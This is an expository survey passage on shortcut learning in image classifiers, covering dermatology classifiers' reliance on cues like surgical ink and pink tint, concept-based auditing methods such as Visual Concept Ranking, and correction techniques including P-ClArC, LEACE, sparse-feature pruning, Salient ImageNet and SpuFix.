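The classifiers also used the skin around the lesion, but inconsistently. Brown spots on it counted towards melanoma in some classifiers and against it in others. Hair was usually associated with the benign version in dermoscopic images but could be associated with the malignant one in clinical images. Deeper skin grooves made Scanoma and ModelDerm more likely to predict that a lesion was benign. In clinical images, darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference and was consistently associated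 with the malignant version, most strongly for the competition-style classifier, whose training images showed only light skin. DeGrave and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected skin tone or lighting, because the generator may change both together.

An attribute that appears often may not have a large effect on the classifier. A slight change in texture could have a large effect and be missed by both dermatologists, while a rare artifact such as a coloured patch would add little to the count. Most pairs also differ in several ways at once, so the generated images show that a combination of changes altered the classifier's answer but provide weaker evidence about each change.

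The researchers could test the effect of an image's overall pink tint on its own, because software can change colour without altering anything else. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and recorded the new predictions. Making images pinker shifted DeepDerm's predictions towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant, which matched what the dermatologists had described. Tint depends on lighting and camera settings, so the same mole could get a different score on a different phone. Nobody had listed tint as a possible shortcut beforehand, so this is among the better examples of an explanation leading to an unknown shortcut, though it took two experts and thousands of image pairs.

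### MONET and the limits of correlation

Kim, Gadgil and colleagues (2024; not the Kim who introduced TCAV) replaced much of the expert labour with a vision-language model in *Transparent medical image AI via an image–text foundation model grounded in medical literature*. Their model, MONET, converts an image and a phrase such as "purple pen" into lists of numbers that are similar when the phrase fits the image. An auditor can use it to score a whole collection of photographs for any concept that can be put into words, without labelling any by hand. The auditor then compares these scores with the classifier's outputs, and a concept that is more common in images with high melanoma scores is flagged as a possible shortcut. This requires only the classifier's outputs, so it also works on commercial systems whose internals are secret.

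Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* that a classifier's answers can correlate with a cue it does not use. Suppose an auditor collects photographs of 100 melanomas and 100 moles, and 80 of the melanomas and 20 of the moles have ink beside them. A perfect classifier that does not use the ink will call 80 of the 100 inked lesions melanoma, and 20 of the 100 without ink. Its answers have a correlation of 0.6 with the presence of ink, but adding ink to a photograph would not change its answer.

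### Visual Concept Ranking

The alternative that Janizek and colleagues propose, Visual Concept Ranking (VCR), combines automatic labels with concept activation vectors. They designed it for large multimodal models, which take images and text together and answer in text. The user asks such a model whether a lesion is benign or malignant, and the probability that it gives to the word "malignant" takes the place of a classifier's score. The procedure, published in February 2026, has four steps:

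1. A vision-language model scores each photograph against each word on a list. The list for the skin experiments consisted of the 20,000 most common English words and a set of dermatological terms.
2. The multimodal model receives each photograph with the same question, and the researchers record its activations at one layer. For each word they fit a regression that predicts the scores from step 1 from these activations. Its weights, scaled to length one, are the concept vector *v*.
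3. They compute the average slope of the output along that vector, ψ = average of ∇*S*(*a*) · *v* over all photographs, where *a* stands for the activations and *S* for the logarithm of the probability of "malignant".
4. They repeat the whole process on random resamples of the photographs and keep the words whose average ψ differs significantly from zero. The Bonferroni correction for 20,000 words requires a *p*-value below 0.0000025.

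Unlike the TCAV score, ψ retains the size of the slope. The significance threshold is a weaker filter than it looks, because the user chooses the number of resamples, and with enough of them even a negligible slope will pass. Increasing the number of words from 500 to 20,000 added only eight seconds to a run of about a minute.

To check ψ against known answers, Janizek and colleagues made simple pictures with eight pairs of features, such as red or green objects and squares or circles. They fine-tuned OpenFlamingo-4B, an open multimodal model, on sets of 400 pictures in which the features predicted the label to different degrees. The true effect of a feature was the difference in the model's output between test pictures with and without it. Across 800 measurements, the correlation between ψ and the true effect was 0.53. It was above 0.6 for six of the pairs but not significantly positive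 for the other two, left or right and top or bottom. VCR therefore can't be trusted with cues that consist of a position, which heatmaps handle well.

Choosing names for the concepts was also a problem. For hollow and filled shapes, the expected words "empty" and "filled" were not significant, so the researchers picked "loops" and "spots" from the highest-ranked words instead. They did the same for striped and solid shapes. Choosing the words after seeing the results probably inflates the correlation, and a user who checked only the expected words would have missed a real effect.

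Correlating word scores with outputs worked slightly better than VCR when the test pictures resembled the training pictures, but VCR did better when the two differed. In training, one feature of each pair always accompanied the positive label, while the other appeared in 10% of the positive pictures and 90% of the negative ones. In the test pictures, the researchers reversed the second feature's link to the label, so that it appeared in 80% of the positives and 20% of the negatives. A model trained this way should treat the second feature as evidence against the positive label. VCR gave that feature a negative score in 92% of 60 runs, compared with 18% for the correlational method.

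An auditor who uses photographs from a different hospital is in this situation, so the comparison is relevant, but the design was bound to mislead a correlational method. The correlational method was also a stand-in for MONET, built on a general vision-language model. And because the first feature predicted the label perfectly in training, a model could have ignored the second one, and then both a positive and a negative score would be wrong.

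### Ink and skin type

Xu and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, a commercial multimodal model, judged skin lesions about equally well on light and dark skin when it received only a question. When they added examples with correct answers to the prompt, it improved on dark skin and got worse on light skin. VCR needs access to a model's internals, so Janizek and colleagues looked for an open model with the same behaviour and found OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct.

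They ran VCR separately for light and dark skin, with and without examples in the prompt. In every case except light skin with examples, "tattoo" or "purpura/petechiae" (bleeding under the skin) was among the words that raised the probability of "malignant". The photographs that best matched these concepts actually showed blue and purple pen marks. The researchers therefore predicted that pen marks would raise the model's probability of "malignant" in those three cases but not in the fourth.

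To test it, they had Gemini 3 generate close-ups of light and dark skin and drew four purple dots on each. The dots raised the probability of "malignant" on dark skin whether or not the prompt included examples, but on light skin only when it included none. A cue that the model relies on with one prompt may therefore have no effect with another, so an audit of a multimodal model applies to a particular combination of model and prompt.

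But the generated skin contained no lesions, so the model may have mistaken a dark dot for a mole. The dots would then be a poor imitation of pen marks beside a real lesion. Winkler and colleagues avoided this problem by marking actual moles. The test also doesn't show whether ink explains the change in accuracy. If ink marks suspicious lesions in the test photographs, a model that stops using it on light skin would lose a helpful clue, which fits the observed drop. Nobody has removed the ink from those photographs to see whether the drop disappears.

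VCR also suggested that OpenFlamingo-4B rates lesions on the head as less likely to be malignant. The concepts "collar", "neck" and "teeth" lowered the probability of "malignant", as did "hair", which responded to scalps. The model gave generated images of faces and scalps a significantly lower probability than images of plain skin, again without lesions in the pictures and this time only for light skin. Janizek and colleagues treat this as a bias that could lead to missed cancers. But dermatologists also take a lesion's location into account, as Bissoto and colleagues mention, so the model's use of location is a shortcut only if it gives location more weight than the medical evidence supports.

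### Which cues have passed an image edit

The evidence is strongest for ink and scale bars, because the Heidelberg researchers changed them on real lesions and tested products on the market. The recoloured images provide nearly as strong evidence. For several other cues, the edits involve artificial skin or change more than one thing, and some cues have not been edited.

| Cue | Change to the image | Evidence of reliance |
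|---|---|---|
| Surgical ink | Drawn around real lesions | Confirmed in one approved network |
| Scale bars | Laid over real images | Confirmed for several designs in an approved network |
| Pink tint | Real images recoloured | Confirmed, in opposite directions for different classifiers |
| Purple dots, face or scalp | Added to generated skin without lesions | Confirmed only for such images |
| Hair, brown spots, skin grooves, darker surrounding skin | Generated pairs that differ in several ways | Suggestive for each cue |
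| Rulers in the 2018 classifier | None | Correlation |
| Gel and dark corners in ISIC images | None for each artifact separately | Modest correlation with the diagnosis |

Janizek and colleagues also ran VCR on chest X-rays, where "wiring" ranked among the top concepts and matched images with pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. They call it an obvious shortcut, but they did not test this by adding or removing wires in the images.

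## Removing a shortcut direction or unit, from 2019

Retraining a network takes time and usually requires the training data. A less demanding correction keeps the trained weights and deletes the part of the activations that encodes the shortcut. That part can be a direction, such as a concept activation vector (CAV), or the output of a network component. The main difficulty is that the deleted part often encodes other information needed for the task.

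### Projecting out a direction

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, proposed projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC). It starts from a CAV computed at one layer from images of a single class, some with an artifact and some without. Let *v* be the CAV scaled to length one, *a* the activations of an image at that layer, and *z* the average activations of the images without the artifact. P-ClArC replaces *a* with

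*a*′ = *a* − *v* (*v* · (*a* − *z*))

Here *v* · *a* is the image's position along the artifact direction *v*, and *v* · *z* is the average position of clean images. The formula subtracts the difference between them along *v*. Since *v* · *v* = 1, the new position is *v* · *a* − (*v* · *a* − *v* · *z*) = *v* · *z*, so every image ends up at the clean average along *v*. The part of *a* at right angles to *v* doesn't change.

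The earlier toy model scored a cow as *a*₁ + 3*a*₂, where *a*₁ is cow shape and *a*₂ is grass. Suppose a cow on grass has the activations (1, 3), and let *z* be 0. With the correct vector (0, 1), *v* · *a* is 3 and the result is (1, 3) − 3 × (0, 1) = (1, 0), which removes the grass and leaves the cow shape intact. With the tilted vector (0.6, 0.8), *v* · *a* is again 3, but the result is (1, 3) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.8, 0.6), so some grass remains and the cow-shape activation has changed sign.

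The damage extends to pictures without grass. Because the projection is linear, a developer can fold it into the weights that follow. With the tilted vector, the corrected score is −0.8*a*₁ + 0.6*a*₂. Cow shape now counts against "cow", so the score for a cow on sand, with activations (1, 0), falls from 1 to −0.8.

P-ClArC therefore assumes that the network encodes all other concepts at right angles to *v*, which Anders and colleagues call a strong assumption. If this held, clean images would all have about the same position along *v*, and the projection would hardly change them.

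Anders and colleagues tested the method on VGG-16, a standard ImageNet network, with artifacts such as the mannequin heads in photographs of stoles. Adding the mannequin CAV to the activations of all test images lowered the average score of the correct class from 0.91 to 0.48 and raised the score of "stole" from 0.11 to 0.53. P-ClArC brought the scores back to 0.87 and 0.11. The formula largely guarantees this recovery, because it resets an image's position along *v* no matter how far the experimenters moved it. They recognise that testing with the same vector is not enough, so they also checked heatmaps and the effect on clean images, whose average scores changed by no more than 0.03.

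The heatmaps revealed a real case of a tilted vector. Some photographs of stoles had rounded corners, and all of these also showed the same person in the same blue stole. Applying the projection at an early layer made the corners less important to the output, while applying it at a later layer mainly reduced the importance of the stole.

### Adding the artifact to every class

The same paper introduced augmentative class artifact compensation (A-ClArC), which adds the artifact to images of other classes and continues training with the original labels. Like the altered copies in CAIPI, these examples make the cue useless for predicting the label. Developers can paste a fixed watermark into the images. For a cue such as a mannequin head, they can change the activations at a hidden layer with the P-ClArC formula. In this case, *z* is the average over images that do have the artifact.

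Only the layers after that point are trained, because the vector *v* describes how the earlier layers represent the artifact. If the earlier layers changed, they could begin to represent mannequin heads along another direction while training kept adding the old one. The later layers would then learn to ignore a direction that no longer represented mannequin heads. When Fel and colleagues penalised a fixed direction, the representation of the background moved in this way.

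In a test on handwritten digits, 20% of the training images of one digit had a distinctive colour. When every test image had that colour, some of the trained networks classified only about 10% of them correctly. After further training with the colour spread over all digits, every network came close to its usual accuracy of 99%.

The results on ImageNet were less uniform. Pasting the artifact into training images clearly helped with Chinese characters on pictures of cartons and with the cutting pattern of jigsaw puzzles. It helped slightly with mannequin heads and very little with a watermark on garbage trucks, which had barely affected the uncorrected network. The gains were larger when Anders and colleagues added the CAV at a hidden layer, but they also used that CAV to create the test cases. On unaltered images, the corrected networks were as accurate as networks given the same extra training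 without the artifact.

P-ClArC avoids the extra training, so the network can't learn other features to replace the ones it loses. Delzer and Bender included it in their comparison of correction methods partly because it needs little computation.

### Finding a better direction

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, attribute part of the damage to the linear classifier that produces the CAV. Its weights separate images with a concept from those without it as well as possible, but they may not point in the direction the concept moves the activations.

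In the toy model, the vector a classifier finds for grass can differ from the direction in which grass moves the activations. Suppose bright light raises both activations by the same amount *b*, and grass raises *a*₂ by 1. Pictures without grass then lie at (*b*, *b*) and pictures with grass at (*b*, *b* + 1). The difference *a*₂ − *a*₁ detects grass perfectly in any light, so a classifier would find the vector (−0.71, 0.71), although grass moves the activations along (0, 1). Projecting the classifier's vector out of (1, 3) gives (2, 2), which still contains grass and exaggerates the cow.

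Pahde and colleagues instead use the pattern-based CAV,

*v* ∝ cov(*a*, *t*) ÷ var(*t*)

where *t* records whether each image contains the concept. For a concept that is either present or absent, this is the average of the activations with the concept minus the average without it. In the example it gives (0, 1), as long as both sets of pictures are equally bright on average. If most of the grass pictures contain cows, this vector tilts too. The method cancels variation unrelated to the concept, but it can't separate two concepts that occur together.

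In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) added artifacts to images and compared both kinds of vector with the actual change in a ResNet-18's activations. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

| Artifact | Images used to compute the vector | Classifier | Pattern-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green box beside a computer-generated bird | Same images with and without it | 0.10 | 0.82 |
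| Green box | Ordinary dataset images | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| Light reflection on a skin image | Same images with and without it | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Light reflection | Ordinary dataset images | 0.33 | 0.47 |

The pattern-based vector was closer in every case, and pairs of otherwise identical images helped both methods. In the first row, the classifier's vector was almost at right angles to the change it was supposed to describe.

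Correcting a network with a more accurate direction can still reduce its accuracy on images without the shortcut. Pahde and colleagues tested their pattern-based vector with the RR-ClArC penalty instead of a projection. They used a ResNet-18 trained on skin images, after adding timestamps to 1% of the melanomas. With timestamps on all test images, accuracy rose from 54% to 73% with the pattern-based vector, but only to 59% with the vector from a support vector machine, a common linear classifier. Without timestamps, accuracy fell from 84% to 76% with the pattern-based vector and to 82% with the support vector machine's. Pahde and colleagues also note that the support vector machine is better for detecting whether an image contains a concept.

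### Correcting only some images

Some shortcut directions also represent features that the network needs for valid predictions. For example, a horse classifier may use striped hurdles as a shortcut, but removing the hurdle direction can also weaken its response to the stripes that distinguish a zebra from a horse. Bareeva and colleagues found a similar overlap in a skin classifier, where clean images with pale skin or white patches had high values along the reflection direction.

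R-ClArC, a reactive correction, first runs the network normally and then applies the projection only to images that meet a condition. The condition can be that the network predicts a class that the artifact accompanies in the training data, or that a separate detector finds the artifact. The first option requires only a list of classes for each artifact, while the second depends on the detector's accuracy.

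The researchers tested several versions on the ISIC 2019 skin images, correcting for coloured patches, pen marks and reflections. Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy on images without these artifacts, then the accuracy after the researchers added a reflection to every image.

| When the projection applies | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 83.3 / 50.1 | 79.5 / 20.1 | 85.3 / 57.9 |
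| Always (P-ClArC) | 61.0 / 45.1 | 63.8 / 56.8 | 51.5 / 51.7 |
| Predicted class is linked to the artifact | 83.3 / 59.5 | 78.2 / 47.7 | 78.6 / 65.7 |
| Class is linked and the detector finds the artifact | 83.0 / 50.3 | 79.2 / 27.4 | 84.4 / 63.0 |

Applying the projection to every image lowered performance on clean images by 16 to 34 percentage points, and for two of the networks it didn't help on images with reflections either. The reactive versions avoided most of this loss. In EfficientNet-B0, adding the detector preserved performance on clean images but made the correction less effective on images with reflections, presumably because the detector missed some of them. VGG-16 performed best on images with reflections when the projection was always applied.

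Removing more directions does more damage. In another experiment, ten background objects served as shortcuts for one of ten classes of computer-generated birds. Projecting out all ten directions reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images from 93.3% to 3.6%, which is worse than guessing. With both conditions in place, accuracy stayed at 93.3%.

Reactive correction does not make the projection itself more precise. If the vector overlaps with signs of cancer, the projection still weakens those signs in an image of a melanoma with a coloured patch beside it, which is the kind of image that most needs correcting.

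### What linear erasure guarantees

After P-ClArC removes one direction, a new linear classifier may still find the artifact along another. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues published in 2020, trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, projects out the classifier's vector, and repeats both steps on the remaining activations until a new classifier does no better than guessing. Each round removes a dimension from the activations. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only one calculation. It makes the average activations the same with and without the concept while changing the activations as little as possible.

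Once the averages match, a linear model can do no better, as measured by its training loss, than to give every image the same probability of containing the concept. This guarantee is exact for the data used in the calculation, but it doesn't cover nonlinear models. Suppose that after erasure the pictures with grass lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those with sand at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), in equal numbers. Both averages are (0, 0), yet the product *a*₁*a*₂ is 1 for grass and −1 for sand. A later layer with two ReLU units can compute

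ReLU(*a*₁ + *a*₂) + ReLU(−*a*₁ − *a*₂)

which is 2 for grass and 0 for sand. The next linear step can then use the background again.

Fel and colleagues applied LEACE at the ninth layer of DINOv2 while training all of the network's weights on the version of Waterbirds in which bird and background always matched. At that layer, a newly trained linear classifier could barely detect the background (AUC 0.59), but a nonlinear one detected it with an AUC above 0.98. Within two layers, a linear classifier could detect it again. When the researchers froze the layers up to the point of erasure, erasure methods came close to the worst-group accuracy achieved by training on balanced data. The frozen layers could not adapt to the erasure, and the background direction had been computed from pictures of the same birds on land and on water.

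Erasure can also remove too much. Kumar, Tan and Sharma argue in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) that a classifier trained to detect a concept is likely to also use correlated features, even when the concept's own features would be enough. For instance, a classifier separating cows on grass from camels on sand gets a wider margin by using both the animal and the background. Bareeva and colleagues cite this paper as showing that INLP can remove features relevant to the task.

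The loss can be severe even with a method that keeps its guarantee, as in the example of the thousand photographs of cows and camels. Let *a*₁ be 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, and *a*₂ be 1 for grass and 0 for sand. The average activations (*a*₁, *a*₂) are (0.98, 1) on grass and (0.02, 0) on sand. To make these averages equal, LEACE has to remove most of the difference between the animals too. Only the combination *a*₁ − 0.96*a*₂, which is uncorrelated with grass, survives.

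| Group | Images | Value after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 490 | 0.04 |
| Cow on sand | 10 | 1 |
| Camel on grass | 10 | −0.96 |
| Camel on sand | 490 | 0 |

In 98% of the photographs, cows and camels then differ by only 0.04, which a little noise would hide. If the four groups were equal in size, cow shape would be uncorrelated with grass, and the erasure would leave *a*₁ unchanged. Computing the erasure from pictures of cows alone would also leave it unchanged, because cow shape would be the same in every example. Both solutions require someone to label the backgrounds and find enough images of the rare combinations. Delzer and Bender found that this dependence on group labels hinders many correction methods in practice.

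### Pruning units, heads and sparse features

Another way to correct a shortcut is to switch off components of the network. Single units are poor targets because many respond to both the shortcut and core features, so researchers have looked for components with a narrower role.

Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (2024), start from images whose explanations the user has accepted. If someone downloads a horse classifier and has only photographs without copyright tags, a feature that responds to tags will stay inactive on all of them. Pruning the features that stay inactive on these photographs can therefore remove a shortcut that nobody has noticed. It can also remove a valid feature, so the photographs have to cover the kinds of images the classifier will be used on.

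Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) worked with CLIP, a vision-language model whose image representation is largely a sum of contributions from attention heads, components that combine information from different parts of the image. They matched each head's output with descriptive phrases and found that some heads specialised in locations. Removing such heads raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without retraining. The phrases made it easy to choose the heads, but only because the researchers already knew that the background was the shortcut.

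SHIFT, a method by Marks and colleagues (2024), applies the same kind of judgement to the features of a sparse autoencoder. It finds the features that most affect a classifier's output, and a person inspects them and removes those that are irrelevant to the task. The main test used a classifier trained to predict people's professions from biographies in which gender always matched the profession. SHIFT doesn't need examples in which gender and profession don't match, but the person has to understand the features well enough to judge them.

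In April 2026, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues presented *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, which replaces this inspection with a small set of labelled images. They train a sparse autoencoder on the activations just before a classifier's final layer. For each learned feature, they compute the correlation between its activation and the presence of the shortcut in the labelled images. They then set the 1% of features with the highest correlations to zero, convert the rest back into ordinary activations, and pass these to the unchanged final layer.

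They compared the method with last-layer retraining, which trains a new final layer on images balanced between the groups. Half of the benign skin images and 0.5% of the malignant ones had coloured patches. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Data and network | Uncorrected | Pruning, 25 labels per group | Last-layer retraining, 25 | Pruning, 200 | Last-layer retraining, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
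| Skin images, ResNet-50 | 33.5 | 74.9 | 20.6 | 74.8 | 73.0 |
| Skin images, AlexNet | 38.6 | 52.8 | 47.0 | 58.9 | 66.1 |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 83.6 | 83.4 |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2 | 41.2 | 58.4 | 50.3 | 57.0 |

Pruning has the greatest advantage when labels are scarce and the network is a ResNet-50. On Waterbirds with AlexNet, an older and simpler network, last-layer retraining was better at both sizes, and training on equal-sized groups did better still, at 72.1% with 200 labels per group. Pruning raised average group accuracy in all four cases, but on Waterbirds with AlexNet, the other groups lost some accuracy as the worst group gained. With 25 labels per group, worst-group accuracy rose by 21 points, which alone would raise the average of the four groups by more than 5 points, but the average rose by only 3.7. The test sets had only 100 images per group,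 so the small differences in the last two columns for ResNet-50 mean little.

The method also worked with labelled images from a single class. Ahsan and colleagues used 25 benign skin images with patches and 25 without, and raised ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy to 74.3%, almost as much as with images from all four groups. Developers therefore don't have to find any cancers with patches beside them.

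It is less clear that the pruned features represent only the shortcut. Accuracy barely changed until the researchers had pruned more than 70% of the features. They take this as a sign that shortcut and core features are well separated, but it could also mean that most learned features have little influence on the output. The paper does not include a comparison with pruning features at random.

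## Crowdsourced labels for spurious features in ImageNet, from 2021

Inspecting features by hand, as SHIFT requires, is much harder at the scale of ImageNet. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features in the layer before its output, so with 1,000 classes there are about two million feature-class pairs to judge. For *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2022) narrowed these down to a few per class and paid online workers to judge them. The workers only had to recognise what a feature responded to and decide whether that was part of the object, without guessing which shortcuts a network might use.

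### Sorting features by vote

A feature here is the activation of one unit in the penultimate layer, and the score for a class is a weighted sum of these activations plus a constant. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take a ResNet-50 that has had adversarial training, which makes it robust to small changes in the image. Collect the training images that it assigns to a class and average each feature's activation over them.
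2. Multiply each average by the feature's weight in the class score, and keep the five features with the largest products.
3. For each feature, show workers the five images that activate it most, heatmaps of where it responds, and copies of the images altered to amplify whatever it responds to. Add the name and definition of the class and three example pictures.
4. Ask five workers whether the feature focuses on the main object, a separate object or the background. If a majority choose either of the last two, label the feature spurious for that class. Otherwise, label it core.
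5. Find more images of the class that strongly activate the feature, and use its activation map on each one as a mask for the cue.

An earlier method selected features associated with a network's errors. That would miss a shortcut that helps the network classify every available picture correctly, so Singla and Feizi instead selected features by their contribution to the score.

They began with 232 classes, chosen mostly for unusually high or low accuracy. Workers labelled 160 of the 1,160 class-feature pairs spurious, including fingers for "band aid" and food for "plate". In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) extended the labels to all 1,000 classes, and 630 of the 5,000 pairs were spurious. At least one of the five features was spurious for 357 classes, and all five were spurious for 15. The labels apply to pairs because a feature can be spurious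 for one class and core for another. For example, a feature that probably responds to mountains was spurious for skis and marmots but core for valleys and volcanoes.

To check the masks, the researchers took the 260 images of each class that most activated a feature and showed workers the heatmaps for 15 of them. Most workers agreed that the heatmaps marked the same thing for 96.48% of core features and 86.83% of spurious ones. The other 83 spurious features have doubtful masks. The check tests only whether the masks are consistent, not whether the original vote was right.

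### Why the network had to be robust

Adversarial training uses images with small changes chosen to mislead the network. Amplifying a feature in an ordinary network mostly adds noise that people can't interpret, but in a network trained this way it tends to produce recognisable shapes. This helps when a heatmap covers two things. In one picture it covered both a cougar and some wires, and the amplified copy showed that the feature responded to the wires. But workers seem to have made little use of the amplified copies. When explaining their answers, they mentioned the "highlighted" regions more than 1,200 times and the "amplified" ones 29 times.

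Robust networks are less accurate than ordinary ones, so the labels are mainly useful if ordinary networks rely on the same cues, which they may not. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds* (Moayeri, 2022) reports that adversarially trained ResNets use the background more than ordinary ones do. Robust networks may also ignore faint cues, such as scanner noise, that an ordinary network would pick up.

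### Ranking images by their cues

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, tested whether the labels carry over to other models. They ranked the images in each class by

spuriosity(*x*) = average over the class's spurious features of (*r*(*x*) − *μ*) ÷ *σ*

where *r*(*x*) is a feature's activation on image *x*, and *μ* and *σ* are its mean and standard deviation over the class. Otters in water rank high and otters on land rank low. The spurious gap is a model's accuracy on the ten highest-ranked validation images of a class minus its accuracy on the ten lowest.

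All 89 models tested were less accurate on the low-ranked images, by 10 to 30%. The gaps also tended to be large for the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. This is good evidence that the training data largely determines which cues a network learns, and it supports using one network to find cues for others. The gap is a rougher measure of how much a model relies on a cue, because a photograph of an otter on land may be unusual in other ways too.

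In 15.7% of the classes, models did worse when the cue was present. For "car wheel", accuracy was 54.2% lower on the high-ranked images. These images tend to show a whole car, and "car wheel" competes with several labels for types of car. Of the spurious features, 63.8% were core for some other class. Some of these errors are faults in the labels, since many of the pictures contain several objects but have only one ImageNet label.

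Wang and colleagues also used the rankings to correct the networks. They retrained the final layer of five networks on the 100 lowest-ranked training images of each affected class. This reduced the gap by 10 to 20 percentage points and lowered validation accuracy by 1 to 3 points, while training on random images did not close the gap. But they used the same features to select the training images and to define the gap, so the result provides little evidence about cues the workers never saw.

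Besides the familiar gender shortcut, CelebA contains a cue that its users had apparently overlooked. Features important for hair colour focused on faces, and the images at the top and bottom of the ranking showed people of different races. Wang and colleagues concluded that a model may associate brown skin with brown hair and fail on blond people with brown skin.

### Adding noise to part of an image

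The masks allow a more direct test of reliance. If a network doesn't use a region, noise there should not affect its answer. Singla and Feizi replaced each image *x* with

*x*′ = *x* + *σ*(*z* ⊙ *m*)

where *z* is random noise, *m* is the mask, ⊙ multiplies them pixel by pixel, and *σ* sets the strength. They avoided blacking out regions because networks are not used to black patches and might fail for that reason alone.

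A standard ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the "drake" images correctly. Adding noise to any spurious region, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding noise to any core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Averaged over classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core ones.

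Singla and colleagues later identified problems with this comparison. The core and spurious masks could overlap, the spurious ones were less reliable, and the two accuracies came from different images. They therefore enlarged the core mask slightly and treated everything outside it as spurious. Core accuracy, *C*, is the accuracy with noise outside the core region, and spurious accuracy, *S*, is the accuracy with noise on it. Relative core sensitivity (RCS) divides the difference by the largest difference possible for a model with the same average accuracy under noise:

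RCS = (*C* − *S*) ÷ (2 × min(*ā*, 1 − *ā*)), where *ā* = (*C* + *S*) ÷ 2

Across 42 models, convolutional networks averaged 0.41 and transformers, which combine information between patches of an image, averaged 0.23. The table shows one convolutional network and two transformers.

| Model | No noise | Noise outside the core (*C*) | Noise on the core (*S*) | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 57.6% | 0.46 |
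| DeiT-B/16 | 95.8% | 94.6% | 91.6% | 0.22 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 76.6% | 69.3% | 58.9% | 0.14 |

Singla and colleagues conclude that transformers rely more on spurious features. The DeiT row only weakly supports this, because noise in any part of the image hardly affected that model, and it may still have recognised the object through the noise. The test images also came from ImageNet's training set, so most of the models had already seen them. Wang and colleagues found contrary evidence for CLIP, which did better on natural photographs without the usual cues than its accuracy on photographs with them would predict.

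### Core Risk Minimization

Singla and colleagues also used the masks for training. Core Risk Minimization (CoRM) minimises the expected classification error when there is noise outside the core region. In practice, they added the noise to about half of the training batches, because networks otherwise overfitted to it. They combined this with a penalty on the slope of the loss outside the core region, much like the RRR penalty. These are the results for ResNet-50, averaged over four runs:

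| Training | No noise | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.4% | 52.0% | 12.1% | 0.62 |
| Noise | 73.7% | 59.2% | 11.5% | 0.69 |
| Slope penalty | 75.1% | 54.4% | 12.4% | 0.63 |
| Both | 75.0% | 63.9% | 9.0% | 0.76 |

The combination raised core accuracy by almost 12 points without lowering ordinary accuracy. Some of this gain probably came from the network learning to tolerate noise, since training and testing used the same kind. But noise on the object reduced accuracy more after the correction, which tolerance alone would not explain, so the network probably relied more on the object. Photographs without the usual cue would be a better test.

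A network that ignores all context may also lose useful evidence. In one picture, most of a matchstick was outside the frame, and the flame led the robust network to the right answer. In another, what looked like a cloudy sky led it to call a fireboat an airship. Cases like the fireboat seem more common. Singla and colleagues found 84 classes in which images wrongly assigned to the class had stronger spurious features and weaker core features than correctly classified images. The reverse was true in 17 classes.

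### Cues that trigger a class on their own

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for a more serious fault, which they call harmful spurious features. A spurious feature is harmful if it is enough to make a classifier predict a class whose object is absent, for example if the classifier predicts "hummingbird" for an image of a bird feeder with no hummingbird.

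They used combinations of units instead of single units. For each image of a class, they multiplied every penultimate-layer activation by its weight in the class score, then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these products varied most across the class. The class score is then the sum of a constant and one contribution *α* per component. Because the components are at right angles to each other, they tend to pick out different kinds of image, while the most important single units often pick out similar ones. In Singla and Feizi's network, the top five units for "hummingbird" did not pick out the feeder, which is visible in about 15% of the training images, but the top five components did.

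For each component, the researchers started from a plain grey image and altered it to increase *α*. A component was suspect if, for example, the resulting image showed a feeder without a bird and the network confidently classified it as a hummingbird. One machine learning researcher inspected ten components for each class, taking about 45 seconds per class, and a second person checked the positive findings. The two agreed on 322 harmful features in 233 classes.

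The Spurious ImageNet test set contains real photographs that show the cue without the object, 75 for each of 100 features. A model's score is its AUC for telling these photographs apart from images of the class, averaged over the features. This test gives stronger evidence that a model relies on a cue than adding noise does, because the photographs are natural and the object is missing. However, a photograph qualified only if at least two of four chosen classifiers got it wrong, so the set can't show how often a typical photograph of a cue, such as a bird feeder, causes an error.

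Their correction, SpuFix, subtracts a harmful component's contribution from the class score whenever it is positive:

new score = old score − Σ max(*α*, 0)

It needs no retraining, and a matching step transfers the components to other networks.

| Model | AUC before | AUC after SpuFix |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L, trained on ImageNet only | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L, first trained on ImageNet-21k | 0.910 | 0.913 |

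SpuFix helped the robust network considerably, though it lowered its accuracy by 0.6 points, but made little difference to the stronger networks. Training first on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with many more classes, helped ConvNeXt-L far more than SpuFix did. Bird feeders and eucalyptus have their own labels in that collection, so training rewards a network for distinguishing them from hummingbirds and koalas.

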